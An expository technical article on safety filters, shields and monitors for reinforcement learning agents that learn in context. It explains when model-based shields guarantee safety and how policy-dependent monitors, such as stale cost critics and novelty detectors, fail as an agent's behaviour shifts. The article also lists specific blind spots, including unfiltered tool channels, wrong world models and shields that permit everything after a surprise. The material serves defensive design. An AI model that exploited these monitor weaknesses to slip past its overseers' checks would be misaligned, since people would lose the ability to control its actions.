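# Runtime shields and safety monitors for agents that learn within their context window

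## Agents that learn without changing their weights, and the tools meant to keep them safe

In-context reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which an agent gets better at a task by reading a growing record of its own attempts, without changing its neural network's weights. A safety filter is a separate mechanism that checks an agent's actions while it runs and overrides the dangerous ones. Control engineers developed safety filters for robots and vehicles, and researchers have only recently connected them with in-context reinforcement learning. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2026) knew of no earlier study of whether agents that learn this way stay safe while they adapt.

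### Learning from the context

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network with weights θ. The probability that it takes action a in state s is written π_θ(a | s). The agent learns when the algorithm adjusts θ to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

An in-context learner's policy, π_θ(a | s, H), has one more input, the context H, which holds the states, actions and rewards of every earlier episode on the task and of the current episode so far. An episode is one attempt, from a starting state to an end. The weights θ are set in pretraining and stay fixed after deployment, but H gains an entry at every step, so the network can respond differently when the agent returns to a state. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and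 colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting rise in performance in-context improvement.

The first striking demonstration used bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Researchers tested a pretrained network on bandits whose best machines were the opposite of those in its training problems, so a memorised habit would have done badly. The network still performed nearly as well as standard bandit algorithms, which do update their parameters. Many researchers infer that the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an action, carries out a learning algorithm. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as the only plausible explanation. The survey is more cautious, suggesting that early systems may instead work out which training task the new one resembles and act as if they were back in that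 task. Under either explanation, the agent's actions in a given state change as H grows, which is enough to cause difficulties for a monitor.

### Two kinds of pretraining

Supervised pretraining trains a network to imitate a learning algorithm. The best-known version comes from *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). The paper ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each of many tasks and saved the entire history, from the first attempts to convergence. It then trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict each action from the current state and the history H before it. The loss for a logged action A in state S is −log π_θ(A | S, H). Late actions in such a history are better than early ones, so a network that predicts both well has to reproduce the improvement. At deployment, the context starts empty and fills with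 the agent's own experience. According to the survey, networks pretrained on histories that improve quickly also improve quickly on new tasks.

Reinforcement pretraining is older. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to train a recurrent network, which carries internal activations from step to step, on many tasks. The network received observations, actions, rewards and end-of-episode signals, and it kept its activations between episodes of the same task. Pretraining slowly changed the weights until they encoded a fast learning procedure, while the activations stored what that procedure had learned about the current task. In later systems, a transformer reads the record of observations, actions and rewards directly. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one of these systems, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent,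 adapts about as fast as people do in a large space of simulated tasks. Its performance also rose with the length of the context it could read.

A safety engineer knows more about how a distilled agent will explore than about how one trained by reinforcement pretraining will, because the distilled agent explores roughly as its source algorithms did, and someone wrote those algorithms. Reinforcement pretraining favors whatever way of exploring earns more reward over several episodes, and nobody specifies that behavior in advance.

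### Language models that improve between attempts

Language models show a related effect even without pretraining aimed at it. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. The model scored the steps of each attempt itself, without outside feedback, and the researchers put all earlier attempts and their scores into the next prompt. The prompts alternately told the model to try something different and to build on its best attempts. Within 50 attempts, it solved 90% of 100 puzzles at least once, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and a checker picked the best. Performance fell when the researchers removed the scores or kept only the last three attempts.

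Whether the reward does much of the work is in dispute. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, let a model accumulate attempts on programming problems and on text-based science tasks, and then flipped the rewards, randomised them or left them out. The improvement curve hardly moved. In a second experiment they held the stored attempts fixed and tested six models, which gave 360 pairs of a problem and a model. In 213 pairs the context brought no improvement at all. In 133 it helped, but the true rewards did no better than false ones, and in only 14 did the true rewards beat both the flipped and the random ones. (Ties count among the 133, which tilts the tally somewhat.)

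Exposure alone had a larger effect. With ten earlier programs in the context, the share of new programs that matched one of them rose from 16.3% to 34.3%, and the lowest-scoring program gained more than the highest-scoring one. If the same holds for agents that use tools, leaving a harmful action in the context could make it more likely, whatever penalty is written next to it. This inference is tentative because it extrapolates from programming exercises.

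Training can make language models much better at learning within their context window. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on five games. The model had three attempts at each game instance and was rewarded for the number of successes across all three. On two games absent from training, its success rate at the third attempt was 55% in a maze and 59% in the code-breaking game Mastermind, compared with 22% and 27% before this training. A control model trained on the same five games one attempt at a time reached 45% in the maze but only 21% in Mastermind.

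Lin and colleagues also counted the new states each model entered after a failure. In the attempt following a first failure, the trained model entered 4.69 on average, compared with 1.64 for the untrained model. The control model entered 4.11, so most of the increase came with reinforcement learning of any kind. This exploration is harmless in a maze, but elsewhere it means that an agent that has just failed is likely to do something it has not done before.

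### Rewards, costs and budgets

To say what safe learning would be, researchers add a second signal to the reward. A constrained Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state, a distribution over starting states, an episode length T, a reward function r(s, a), a cost function c(s, a) and a budget δ ≥ 0. After every action the agent receives a reward and a cost. Let G be the sum of the rewards in an episode and G_c the sum of the costs. The task is then

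maximise E[G] subject to E[G_c] ≤ δ.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini et al., 2026) describes typical test cases. In one, a simulated runner incurs cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit that it cannot see. In another, a robot with a broken distance sensor must reach a goal among hazards that it cannot detect until it touches them. Such an agent's context records costs along with rewards. Many also receive the remaining budget B as an input. B starts each episode at δ and falls with every cost, so that B_{t+1} = max(0, B_t − C_{t+1}), where C_{t+1} is the cost of the latest action.

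For an in-context learner the constraint has to cover the learning as well as its result. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* therefore considers K episodes on one unseen task, with θ fixed throughout:

maximise E[G(τ_1) + … + G(τ_K)] subject to E[G_c(τ_k)] ≤ δ for every k,

where τ_k is the k-th episode. The words "for every k" are demanding. In the first episode the agent may know nothing about where the hazards are, and it has to meet the same budget as in the last. (SCARED, the training method in that paper, aims at exactly this constraint.)

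A budget of this kind limits the average cost per episode. With δ = 10, a policy complies even if it incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, provided the other nine have no cost. The constraint forbids incurring any cost only when δ is zero and costs are never negative.

### The three parts of a safety filter

Control engineers usually start by specifying what is forbidden. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) begins with a failure set, the states that a system must never enter, such as a collision. To avoid them, the system must stay in the safe set, the states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A drone flying towards a wall too fast to turn away has already left the safe set, even though it has not yet crashed, so avoiding failure states one step at a time is not enough.

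A safety filter sits between the task policy, the agent's own rule for choosing actions, and the world. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, give the standard definition in three parts:

- a monitor Δ, which judges whether a proposed action preserves safety;
- a fallback policy, which can keep the system inside the safe set;
- an intervention rule φ, which decides what the system finally does.

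In the simplest case φ(s, a) = a when Δ(s, a) ≥ 0, and otherwise φ(s, a) is the fallback policy's action.

Automatic emergency braking in a car works this way. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The monitor predicts where the driver's proposed action would put the car a tenth of a second later and checks whether at least 25 metres would remain. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, holding the speed uses 2 metres and leaves 28, so the filter lets the driver continue. At 26 metres, it would leave only 24, so the filter applies the brakes. The fallback policy is to brake until the car stops.

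This filter switches between two commands, as most filters do, according to *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026). Abrupt switching can make a machine jerk back and forth at the edge of the safe set. Some filters therefore choose the safe action closest to the proposed one, and others mix the two commands. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), for example, describes a filter that monitors the same stopping margin and blends braking into the command once the margin gets small.

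A shield is a safety filter that restricts or replaces actions so that a stated safety property holds, classically using a model of the environment. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) uses the same three parts to rebuild guardrails, the runtime checks on a language-model agent's actions.

Hsu and colleagues show that a perfect filter would override only actions that take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The arrangement is attractive because the designer of the task policy could then pursue performance and leave safety to the filter. A general theorem gives conditions under which real filters also keep a system safe for all time.

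### A frozen map and a shifting policy

An in-context learner does not fit neatly into this division, although in one sense its policy never changes. The map from (s, H) to action probabilities is the same at every step, so anyone who has saved the context can feed it back in and recompute the probabilities behind any past action.

Now take an observer who sees the state and not the context. At step t that observer is watching the policy

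μ_t(a | s) = π_θ(a | s, H_t),

and μ_t can differ at every step, because H_t does. The maze experiments by Lin and colleagues contain a plain instance. In its third attempt the model reached a square from which it had earlier gone up and failed, noted this, and went right. The square, the surroundings in view and the weights were all as before.

Counting the context as part of the state, x = (s, H), makes the policy stationary again. This is mathematically sound, and Hsu and colleagues allow for filters that work on everything a system has observed so far. But it does little for testing, because no x occurs twice in a deployment as long as H keeps growing. An agent with five actions has 5^100, or roughly 10^70, possible action sequences in its first hundred steps, even without counting the different observations, rewards and costs that might accompany them. A test before deployment samples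 a tiny fraction of these. Most of its samples will also have short contexts, unless the testers run it for as long as the agent will run in use.

Safety testing is much easier with a fixed policy π(a | s). Every visit to a state samples from the same distribution, so evidence accumulates, and a test stays valid as long as the environment doesn't change. A policy that is retrained once a month is fixed between updates, and its owners can rerun their tests before releasing each new version. Even if an agent updates its weights after every step, each change is visible in θ. An in-context learner can change its behavior just as often without changing its weights, so a rule to retest whenever the weights change would never trigger a test.

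How much an agent's in-context learning affects a safety monitor depends on what the monitor computes. The braking monitor checks whether the car could still stop after the proposed action, which depends on speed, distance and brakes, but not on what the driver intends to do later. A monitor trained on records of one cautious driver, to estimate how often a given situation ends in a crash, would be accurate only while that driver, or someone who drives the same way, was at the wheel. Such a monitor is policy-dependent, so its estimates can become wrong when an agent's behavior changes as it learns in context.

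## Why a shield built from a model of the world does not need a stable policy

The emergency-braking monitor's output does not depend on who is driving. Control theorists have extended this kind of calculation to any system whose designers can model how its state responds to an action. The resulting theorem holds for every agent, including one whose behavior changes at each step. It does not assume a stable policy, though an exploring agent can violate the assumptions it does make.

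### The safety value of a state

Suppose that taking action a in state s always leads to the state f(s, a). Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin, a number that is negative in the failure states and nowhere else. The distance to the nearest obstacle will do, if it counts as negative after a collision. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have from s onwards, provided it acts as safely as it can. It satisfies the safety Bellman equation:

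V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }.

The worst moment on a path comes either now or later. The term ℓ(s) is the margin now, and max_a V(f(s, a)) is the best the system can still do about the rest. If V(s) ≥ 0, some sequence of actions avoids failure forever. If V(s) < 0, no sequence does, however comfortable the margin is at the moment. The safe set is therefore

Ω = { s : V(s) ≥ 0 },

and the filter admits an action a in state s only if V(f(s, a)) ≥ 0.

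Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so high rewards elsewhere on a path can make up for a collision. This equation takes the minimum instead, so a single collision makes the value of the whole path negative.

To compute V, engineers start with V_0 = ℓ and apply the right-hand side of the equation again and again. After k rounds, V_k(s) is the best worst-case margin over the next k steps. The values can only fall from one round to the next, and with finitely many states they eventually stop changing. (The starting point matters. A constant lower than every margin also satisfies the equation, and a filter that used it would reject every action.)

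Wind, wear and modelling errors also push a system around. The equation allows for them if f has a third input, a disturbance d from a set D, and min over d in D of V(f(s, a, d)) replaces V(f(s, a)). The calculation then resembles a pursuit game, in which the system tries to stay out of the failure set and an imaginary opponent picks the worst disturbance each time. Rufus Isaacs founded the study of such games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. In continuous time the equation becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi type, and engineers call the method Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Without disturbances and over an unlimited horizon, it reads

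min{ ℓ(s) − V(s), max_a ∇V(s) · f(s, a) } = 0,

where f(s, a) is now the rate at which the state changes and ∇V(s) is the gradient of V. The value never exceeds the current margin, and wherever it is below the margin, the best action can just stop it from falling.

All these equations take a maximum over the actions available to the system, and none contains a term for the actions the agent is likely to choose. Wang and colleagues, for instance, compute the safe set of a car on a race track from its two position coordinates, heading, speed and turning rate, none of which describes the driver.

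The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A grid with 100 points per dimension has ten billion cells for that car and a trillion for a system with six dimensions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used the grid method on systems with at most six dimensions. For larger systems, they train neural networks to approximate V, or they avoid V and simulate. In model predictive shielding, the monitor predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and simulates the fallback policy from there. It accepts the action if the simulated system reaches a state of guaranteed safety, such as standing still, without failing on the way. Simulation takes much less computation than a grid, but the filter then rules out every state from which only a better fallback policy could recover.

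### A cart and a wall

A cart runs along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it picks a new speed, which can differ from the old one by at most 1, and moves that many cells. Its state is the pair (v, d), where v is the speed and d is the number of free cells ahead. It crashes if d falls below zero, so d can serve as the margin.

From speed v, the hardest possible braking takes the cart through (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 more cells. A state is therefore safe if d ≥ v(v − 1)/2, and the safety value is V(v, d) = d − v(v − 1)/2. At speed 3 with five free cells, the cart needs three cells to stop, so it is safe with a value of 2. It has three possible actions:

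| Action | New speed | Free cells left | Cells needed to stop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 3 | 1 | admitted |
| Hold speed | 3 | 2 | 3 | rejected |
| Accelerate | 4 | 1 | 6 | rejected |

The next-state values are 2, −1 and −5. The largest is 2, which is less than the current margin of 5, so the safety Bellman equation gives the current state a value of 2.

Holding speed would leave the cart at speed 3 with two free cells. The cart would not crash at this step or the next, but it would then hit the wall even under full braking. Only braking passes the check, whether the agent's context is empty or holds a thousand runs in which speeding worked well.

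### The safety filter theorem

The cart's filter checks a single step, and yet it keeps the cart safe for good. A theorem explains why. Let Ω_f be the set of states from which the fallback policy avoids failure forever, whatever the allowed disturbances do. Suppose that a filter meets two conditions:

- if the monitor accepts action a in state s, every next state that the allowed disturbances can produce lies in Ω_f;
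- if the monitor rejects the action, the filter carries out the fallback policy's action instead.

Then a system that starts in Ω_f never enters the failure set, for any sequence of proposed actions a_0, a_1, a_2, …

We prove by induction that s_t lies in Ω_f at every step t. This holds at t = 0 by assumption. Suppose it holds at step t. If the monitor accepts a_t, the next state lies in Ω_f by the condition on the monitor. If it rejects a_t, the fallback policy acts. That policy avoids failure forever from s_t, so it also avoids failure forever from the next state it reaches, which therefore lies in Ω_f. By induction, s_t lies in Ω_f at every step, and since Ω_f contains no failure states, the system never fails.

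Hsu and colleagues give a more general version, in which the filter can replace a rejected action in any way, as long as the replacement passes the monitor whenever the fallback would. Read literally, their version needs one more condition, because the monitor may raise a false alarm against the fallback itself, and their definitions then don't restrict the filter's next action. The filters they derive from the theorem do not have this problem, and switching to the fallback after every rejection removes it.

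The proof uses the agent's proposal a_t only through the monitor's verdict, so it doesn't matter how the agent chose it. The proposals can come from a fixed policy, a random number generator, an opponent who has read the filter's source code, or an in-context learner π_θ(a | s, H) whose context grows at every step. With one check per step, the theorem covers every action sequence, even though there are too many to test before deployment.

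Two sources state this explicitly for policies that depend on history. Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, define a policy as a function of the entire sequence of past states and prove their filter safe for every such policy. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, extend the theorem to AI systems that talk with people. Their agent has an internal state that changes with each exchange, such as a chatbot's encoding of the conversation so far. The guarantee holds for any task policy that reads this state, and for any human behavior within an assumed range. This result is about a formal model, and Bajcsy and Fisac noted that engineers had until then built such filters only for physical systems.

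The argument does need the fallback policy to be stable. If the fallback changed its behavior between steps, the monitor's earlier prediction of where it leads would no longer apply. Some filters store a plan to keep the fallback fixed. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) allows an action only if it has found a sequence of controls that ends in a set where the robot can stay safe. For many robots, a sequence that slows them down is enough.

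### Shields as games

Computer scientists reached the same conclusion through formal verification, which proves programs correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the valve stays open for at least three seconds". The abstraction is a coarse, finite-state model that lists everything the environment might do.

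The algorithm combines the abstraction and the specification into a game. In each round, the environment picks an observation that the abstraction allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if the play violates the specification. To solve the game, the algorithm starts with all the states that do not violate the specification. It then deletes every state in which some observation leaves the system with no action that leads to a remaining state, and repeats this until no more states need deleting. The remaining states form the winning region W, the discrete counterpart of the safe set Ω. The shield permits an action exactly when the next game state lies in W.

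Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds. The agent has to learn which water levels save energy. If it opens the valve at 94 litres, up to 6 litres can flow in before it may close the valve again, and the tank may overflow. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the valve is closed, the tank can lose up to 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps enough water in the tank to cover that loss. The game used to compute the shield has 602 states, and the computer found the shield in less than a second.

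This shield needs memory to record how long ago the valve last changed. That memory covers the valve and the specification, and holds no information about how the agent tends to act.

The method was meant for agents that are still learning. Alshiekh and colleagues write that it ensures correctness "regardless of how fast the learning process converges". Their work predates shields for in-context learners, so they tested it on agents that learn by updating a table or a network's weights. In one test, a simulated car learned to drive round a block while its network changed. The car never crashed with a shield, but was still crashing at the end of the simulation without one. The shield can remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replace them afterwards. If it replaces them, it has to stay on after training, because the finished policy may still propose unsafe actions.

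The paper requires the shield, not the agent's policy, to be stable. If the agent offers a ranked list of actions and none is safe, the shield must draw a replacement from a probability distribution that stays the same over time. Otherwise the proof that the agent eventually learns an optimal policy fails, although safety is unaffected.

So the belief that shields assume a fixed policy is wrong for shields of this kind, though it is right for policy-dependent monitors.

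### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee depends on five things: a correct model of the world or a correct bound on its errors, a state that the monitor can observe, a start inside the safe set, a fallback that works, and a specification that includes the harm in question. Designers usually check these under the conditions they expect, but an agent that is still learning may take the system outside those conditions.

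Of the five, the model is the most likely to be wrong. Suppose the cart's designers measured its braking on a dry floor, and the agent tries a route across a wet patch where the first attempt to brake has no effect. At speed 3, the cart then needs six cells to stop instead of the three the shield calculated. If the designers had allowed for one failed braking attempt, the shield would have been correct on the wet patch, but it would also have slowed the cart on every dry floor. Engineers call the conditions a guarantee covers its operational design domain. Some shields estimate the model while the agent runs, to cover more conditions without assuming the worst everywhere.

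A shield computed by solving a game can fail abruptly. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield only has to work in environments that match the abstraction, so if the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won by the system. Every action then keeps the game won, so the shield permits everything from then on. A designer could easily add an emergency stop for this case, because the shield's state records the mismatch.

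Learned approximations of V introduce a different kind of error. Hsu and colleagues warn that filters based on neural networks come with no guarantee by themselves. Statistical methods can supply a probabilistic guarantee, provided that training and deployment conditions follow the same distribution. An exploring agent may violate that condition by changing which states the system visits. If the approximation wrongly admits one action in a thousand, an agent that picks at random will seldom take it, but an agent that learns from rewards may repeat it if it was rewarded the first time. This possibility is a reason to distrust an average error rate, though no experiment described here tests it.

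Even a correct model is of little use if the monitor cannot observe the state. The robot with the broken distance sensor, from the earlier test cases, detects hazards only by touching them, so its monitor has no value for d. A robot can still explore an unknown place if its monitor treats whatever it has not seen as dangerous, as Hsu and colleagues prove for an unmapped building. Their filter rejects any action after which the robot could not brake to a stop within the space its sensors have already found to be free. The robot can otherwise learn and explore freely, and the known free space grows as it does. The proof requires the building to be static. If a door closes or a person steps out, free space can become an obstacle, and the filter's earlier verdicts no longer guarantee safety.

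The starting condition can fail even in the middle of a run. No filter can prevent a crash once a cart is at speed 3 with two free cells ahead. The system can be in such a state if someone switches the filter on too late, or if a human operator hands over control at a bad moment. Any of the failures above can also lead to it, because one surprise may push the system out of the safe set. From then on the theorem no longer applies, and the fallback can at best limit the damage.

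The theorem holds even if the fallback is poor. As Bajcsy and Fisac note, a weak fallback only makes the set Ω_f smaller, so the filter intervenes more often. The danger is a fallback that performs worse than the monitor's model predicts. An agent can cause this through a series of individually harmless actions. For example, if the cart has accelerated and braked hard fifty times in a row, its brakes may be too hot to work as modeled. Including brake temperature in the monitor's state can prevent this, but only if someone anticipates the problem.

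The specification has the same weakness, and engineering cannot fully remove it. The cart's margin includes only the distance to the wall. If the agent finds that rapid changes of speed earn more reward, the filter will allow all of them, even if they throw the cargo off. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish the true failure set, in which a person comes to harm, from the failure set that the AI system infers. Their theorem covers only the inferred set. In their example, a chatbot tells a child to put a bowl of popcorn in the microwave without asking what the bowl is made of. If the inferred set has no entry for metal bowls, the system treats the whole conversation as safe.

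The theorem also assumes that the agent can affect the world only through actions that pass the filter. This is obviously true for a cart with one motor, but it needs checking for an agent with many tools.

### What a change of policy still affects

A change in the agent's behavior does affect how often the filter intervenes and how much reward the agent earns. Consider two agents that start at rest, ten cells from the wall, and whose goal is to reach the last cell quickly. One never exceeds speed 1 and arrives after ten steps without any intervention. The other proposes to accelerate at every step. It reaches speed 3, the filter brakes three times in a row until the cart stops one cell short, and the cart then creeps forward and arrives at step 7. Neither agent crashes. An in-context learner could behave like the cautious agent in its first episode and like the reckless one in its twentieth.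 Interventions before arrival would rise from zero to three, and crashes would stay at zero.

The fastest safe run takes six steps. The reckless agent loses one step because the filter brakes as hard as it can, although holding speed 1 would also have been safe. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) reduce such losses in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* by computing the full set of safe actions in each state. A filter can then pick the safe action closest to the agent's proposal.

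Hsu and colleagues show that under a perfect filter, an agent that ignores safety can in principle earn as much reward as the best safe policy. The result establishes that such a policy exists, but a given learner may not find it, particularly if its weights are frozen and it was pretrained without a filter. Real filters also exclude part of the largest safe set. Many are built on the assumption that the robot will learn nothing more about its surroundings, for example, so they treat every hidden corner as dangerous throughout the plan. Hsu and colleagues list the design of filters that account for the system's learning as an open problem, because current filters are needlessly cautious.

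A filter can also keep a system perfectly safe but bring it to a standstill. In an experiment by So and colleagues, two agents in a grid world had to stay exactly two cells apart and off the walls. A filter that enforced only these rules left them deadlocked. When the researchers had the filter enforce the whole task, the agents completed it, even when one had been told to get coffee.

Such a filter can enforce rules like "never do X" and "do X within fifty steps" on any agent, but whether the agent meets a goal with no deadline still depends on its policy. Suppose a system has two states, and the agent must eventually reach state 1, which is one step from state 0. Staying in state 0 for one more step never makes the goal unreachable, so the filter never intervenes, and the agent can stay there forever. If there were a deadline, the filter would reject the delay at the last possible step.

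## Monitors that fail when the agent's behaviour shifts

Engineers need a model of the world to compute the safety value of a state, and for many agents no such model exists. Instead, they often train a monitor on records of an agent's behaviour, which is possible even for a robot that sees through a camera. But these records reflect both how the agent acts and how the world responds, and the training does not separate the two.

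A monitor is policy-dependent if replacing the agent with one that will behave differently later would change the monitor's correct output, even though the state, the proposed action and the world stay the same. The emergency-braking monitor is policy-independent by this test.

### Two kinds of future cost

A cost critic takes a state and a proposed action and outputs an estimate of the cost to come. In most cases the estimate is of the policy-specific cost value Q^π(s, a), the expected total cost until the end of the episode if the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on:

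Q^π(s, a) = c(s, a) + E_{s′}[ Σ_{a′} π(a′ | s′) Q^π(s′, a′) ].

The best-continuation value Q* assumes that every later action is the cheapest one available:

Q*(s, a) = c(s, a) + E_{s′}[ min_{a′} Q*(s′, a′) ].

Here s′ is the next state, and both values are zero once the episode has ended. Of the two equations, only the one for Q^π contains the policy π.

Suppose a robot can "advance" to a fork where one branch has a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 10. Early on, the robot takes the high-cost branch with probability 0.05, so Q^π for "advance" is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and a well-trained critic outputs 0.5. Over the next episodes, the robot's context fills with evidence that the high-cost branch earns more reward. The probability rises to 0.8, which raises the true value to 8. Neither the robot's nor the critic's weights have changed, and the critic still outputs 0.5. A monitor that admits any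 action with a predicted cost of up to 1 will therefore admit "advance" both before and after the change.

The change in policy limits how wrong such a stale critic can be. Let ε be the largest total-variation distance between the old and new policies in any state, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. Suppose that n decisions remain after the proposed action and that the remaining cost can never exceed R. Now run both policies side by side in the same world. In any state they share, we can arrange the random draws so that they pick the same action with probability at least 1 − ε. They therefore agree on all n decisions with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, and if they ever disagree, their costs differ by at most R. So

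|Q^new − Q^old| ≤ (1 − (1 − ε)^n) R ≤ nεR.

At the fork, ε = 0.75, n = 1 and R = 10, so the bound is 7.5, which equals the critic's error. Small changes add up in long episodes. With ε = 0.02 and 50 decisions left, the error can reach 64% of R. The argument also covers a policy that changes at every step, as an in-context learner's does, if it always stays within ε of the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kakade and Langford (2002) for the underlying idea that a new policy's risk is at most the old policy's risk plus a penalty for the difference between them.

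No one seems to have directly measured how a stale cost critic performs on an in-context learner. In the nearest experiment, Prinster and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned a small language model to propose higher-scoring sequences in a simulated molecular design problem. Without any control, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. An estimate of that share based only on the first policy's proposals would have missed most of the rise. Because fine-tuning changed the model's weights, the experiment shows how large the problem can be, but not that it occurs in context.

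A stale critic can also make the monitor too strict. If the robot starts out reckless and learns to avoid the high-cost branch, the critic keeps outputting 8 for "advance", whose cost is now 0.5. The monitor then blocks the action, so the robot never reaches the fork and never produces the data that would correct the critic.

### When an old critic is still useful

At the fork, the stale critic correctly gives the costly branch a value of 10, because the cost follows immediately and no later choice affects it. A shield that checks every action would therefore still block the branch. The stale value causes harm when the monitor checks only the opening move, or when nothing can stop the agent later.

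The old value also becomes correct again if the old policy is the fallback. If the engineers save a copy of the early robot and hand control to it after "advance", the expected cost is 0.5, whatever the current robot would have done. A critic for a fixed fallback policy stays accurate as the agent learns because it evaluates the policy that will take over. Model predictive shielding works for the same reason.

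A best-continuation critic correctly outputs 0 for "advance" before and after the learning, because a zero-cost branch exists. The robot is safe only if the shield also blocks the costly branch when the robot reaches it. The shield can do this because Q* at that point is 10 for the costly branch and 0 for the other. The safety filter theorem relies on the same repeated checking.

Learning Q* from data brings back some dependence on the agent. Q* itself does not depend on the agent's policy, but the estimate is accurate only where there is plenty of data, and an exploring agent leaves those regions. Taking the minimum of noisy estimates also favors those that are too low. Prinster and colleagues warn of the same bias when someone compares many policies' estimated risks and deploys the least cautious one that still appears safe.

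*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* describes how a safety filter that replaces unsafe actions during training can turn many different proposed actions into the same executed action, so the critic learns little about the differences between them. The critic's estimates then apply to the agent with its filter in place, and may be badly wrong if somebody later loosens the filter.

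### Simulating the agent's own policy

Engineers can simulate what the agent would do next instead of training a critic. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) describes a shield that does this for agents that learn by updating their weights. Starting from the current state, the shield uses a learned world model to simulate several futures in which the agent takes the proposed action and then follows its policy. A trained classifier checks each future for unsafe states. If the share of unsafe futures exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until it finds one with a safe future. If it finds none, it picks an action at random.

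With five actions and a horizon of ten steps, there are almost ten million action sequences. Bounded prescience shielding, an earlier method, explores all of them, so up to its horizon its verdict doesn't depend on the policy. He et al. sample only what the agent is likely to do under its policy, which saves a great deal of computation and lets them look further ahead. Both methods miss harm that comes after their horizons.

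At the fork, this kind of look-ahead does better than a stale critic if it runs the agent with the latest context, because it finds the probability of 0.8 and rejects "advance". Prediction is harder when the agent would keep learning during the simulated steps. Suppose the robot would currently take the costly branch with probability 0.05, but "advance" brings a surprising reward that raises the probability to 0.8 by the time the robot arrives. A simulation that holds the context H fixed predicts 0.05. To predict the change, it has to add each simulated reward and cost to H and run the network again, so its accuracy is limited by the world model's predictions about places the agent has not yet explored.

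He and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the imagined actions to cover some less likely ones. This should help with small variations on what the agent usually does, but an in-context learner may switch to another plan altogether.

Experiments on robot arms give some idea of how much accuracy a look-ahead monitor loses when it is given the wrong actions. The predictor in *ReAP* (2026) takes a camera image and the short sequence of movements that the robot is about to carry out, and outputs a risk of failure. On OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that turns images and a written instruction into arm movements, the predictor's balanced accuracy was 0.764. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The accuracy fell to 0.665 when the image stayed the same but the movements came from another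 run of the same task. A predictor retrained without any information about the movements reached only 0.603.

*ReAP* removes some of the need to guess what the robot will do, because its predictor receives the robot's already chosen movements as input. In its training data, though, what happens after those few movements still depends on the usual behaviour of the particular policies that were running.

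### Detectors fitted to normal runs

Many robot monitors look for signs that a run is going wrong instead of making predictions. A typical example is the detector in *SAFE* (2025), which reads the run so far, outputs a failure score and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It is trained on both failed and successful runs. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses only successful runs and treats whatever differs from them as a possible failure.

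Inferring failure from unfamiliar observations is a weak step when the agent learns in context. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) measures unfamiliarity with random network distillation. One network has random, frozen weights, and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. Where their outputs differ, the observation is unlike those in the successful runs. Researchers first proposed the technique to make reinforcement learning agents explore, using the difference as a bonus reward. An agent designed to seek out new situations would therefore set off this detector even when it is working as intended.

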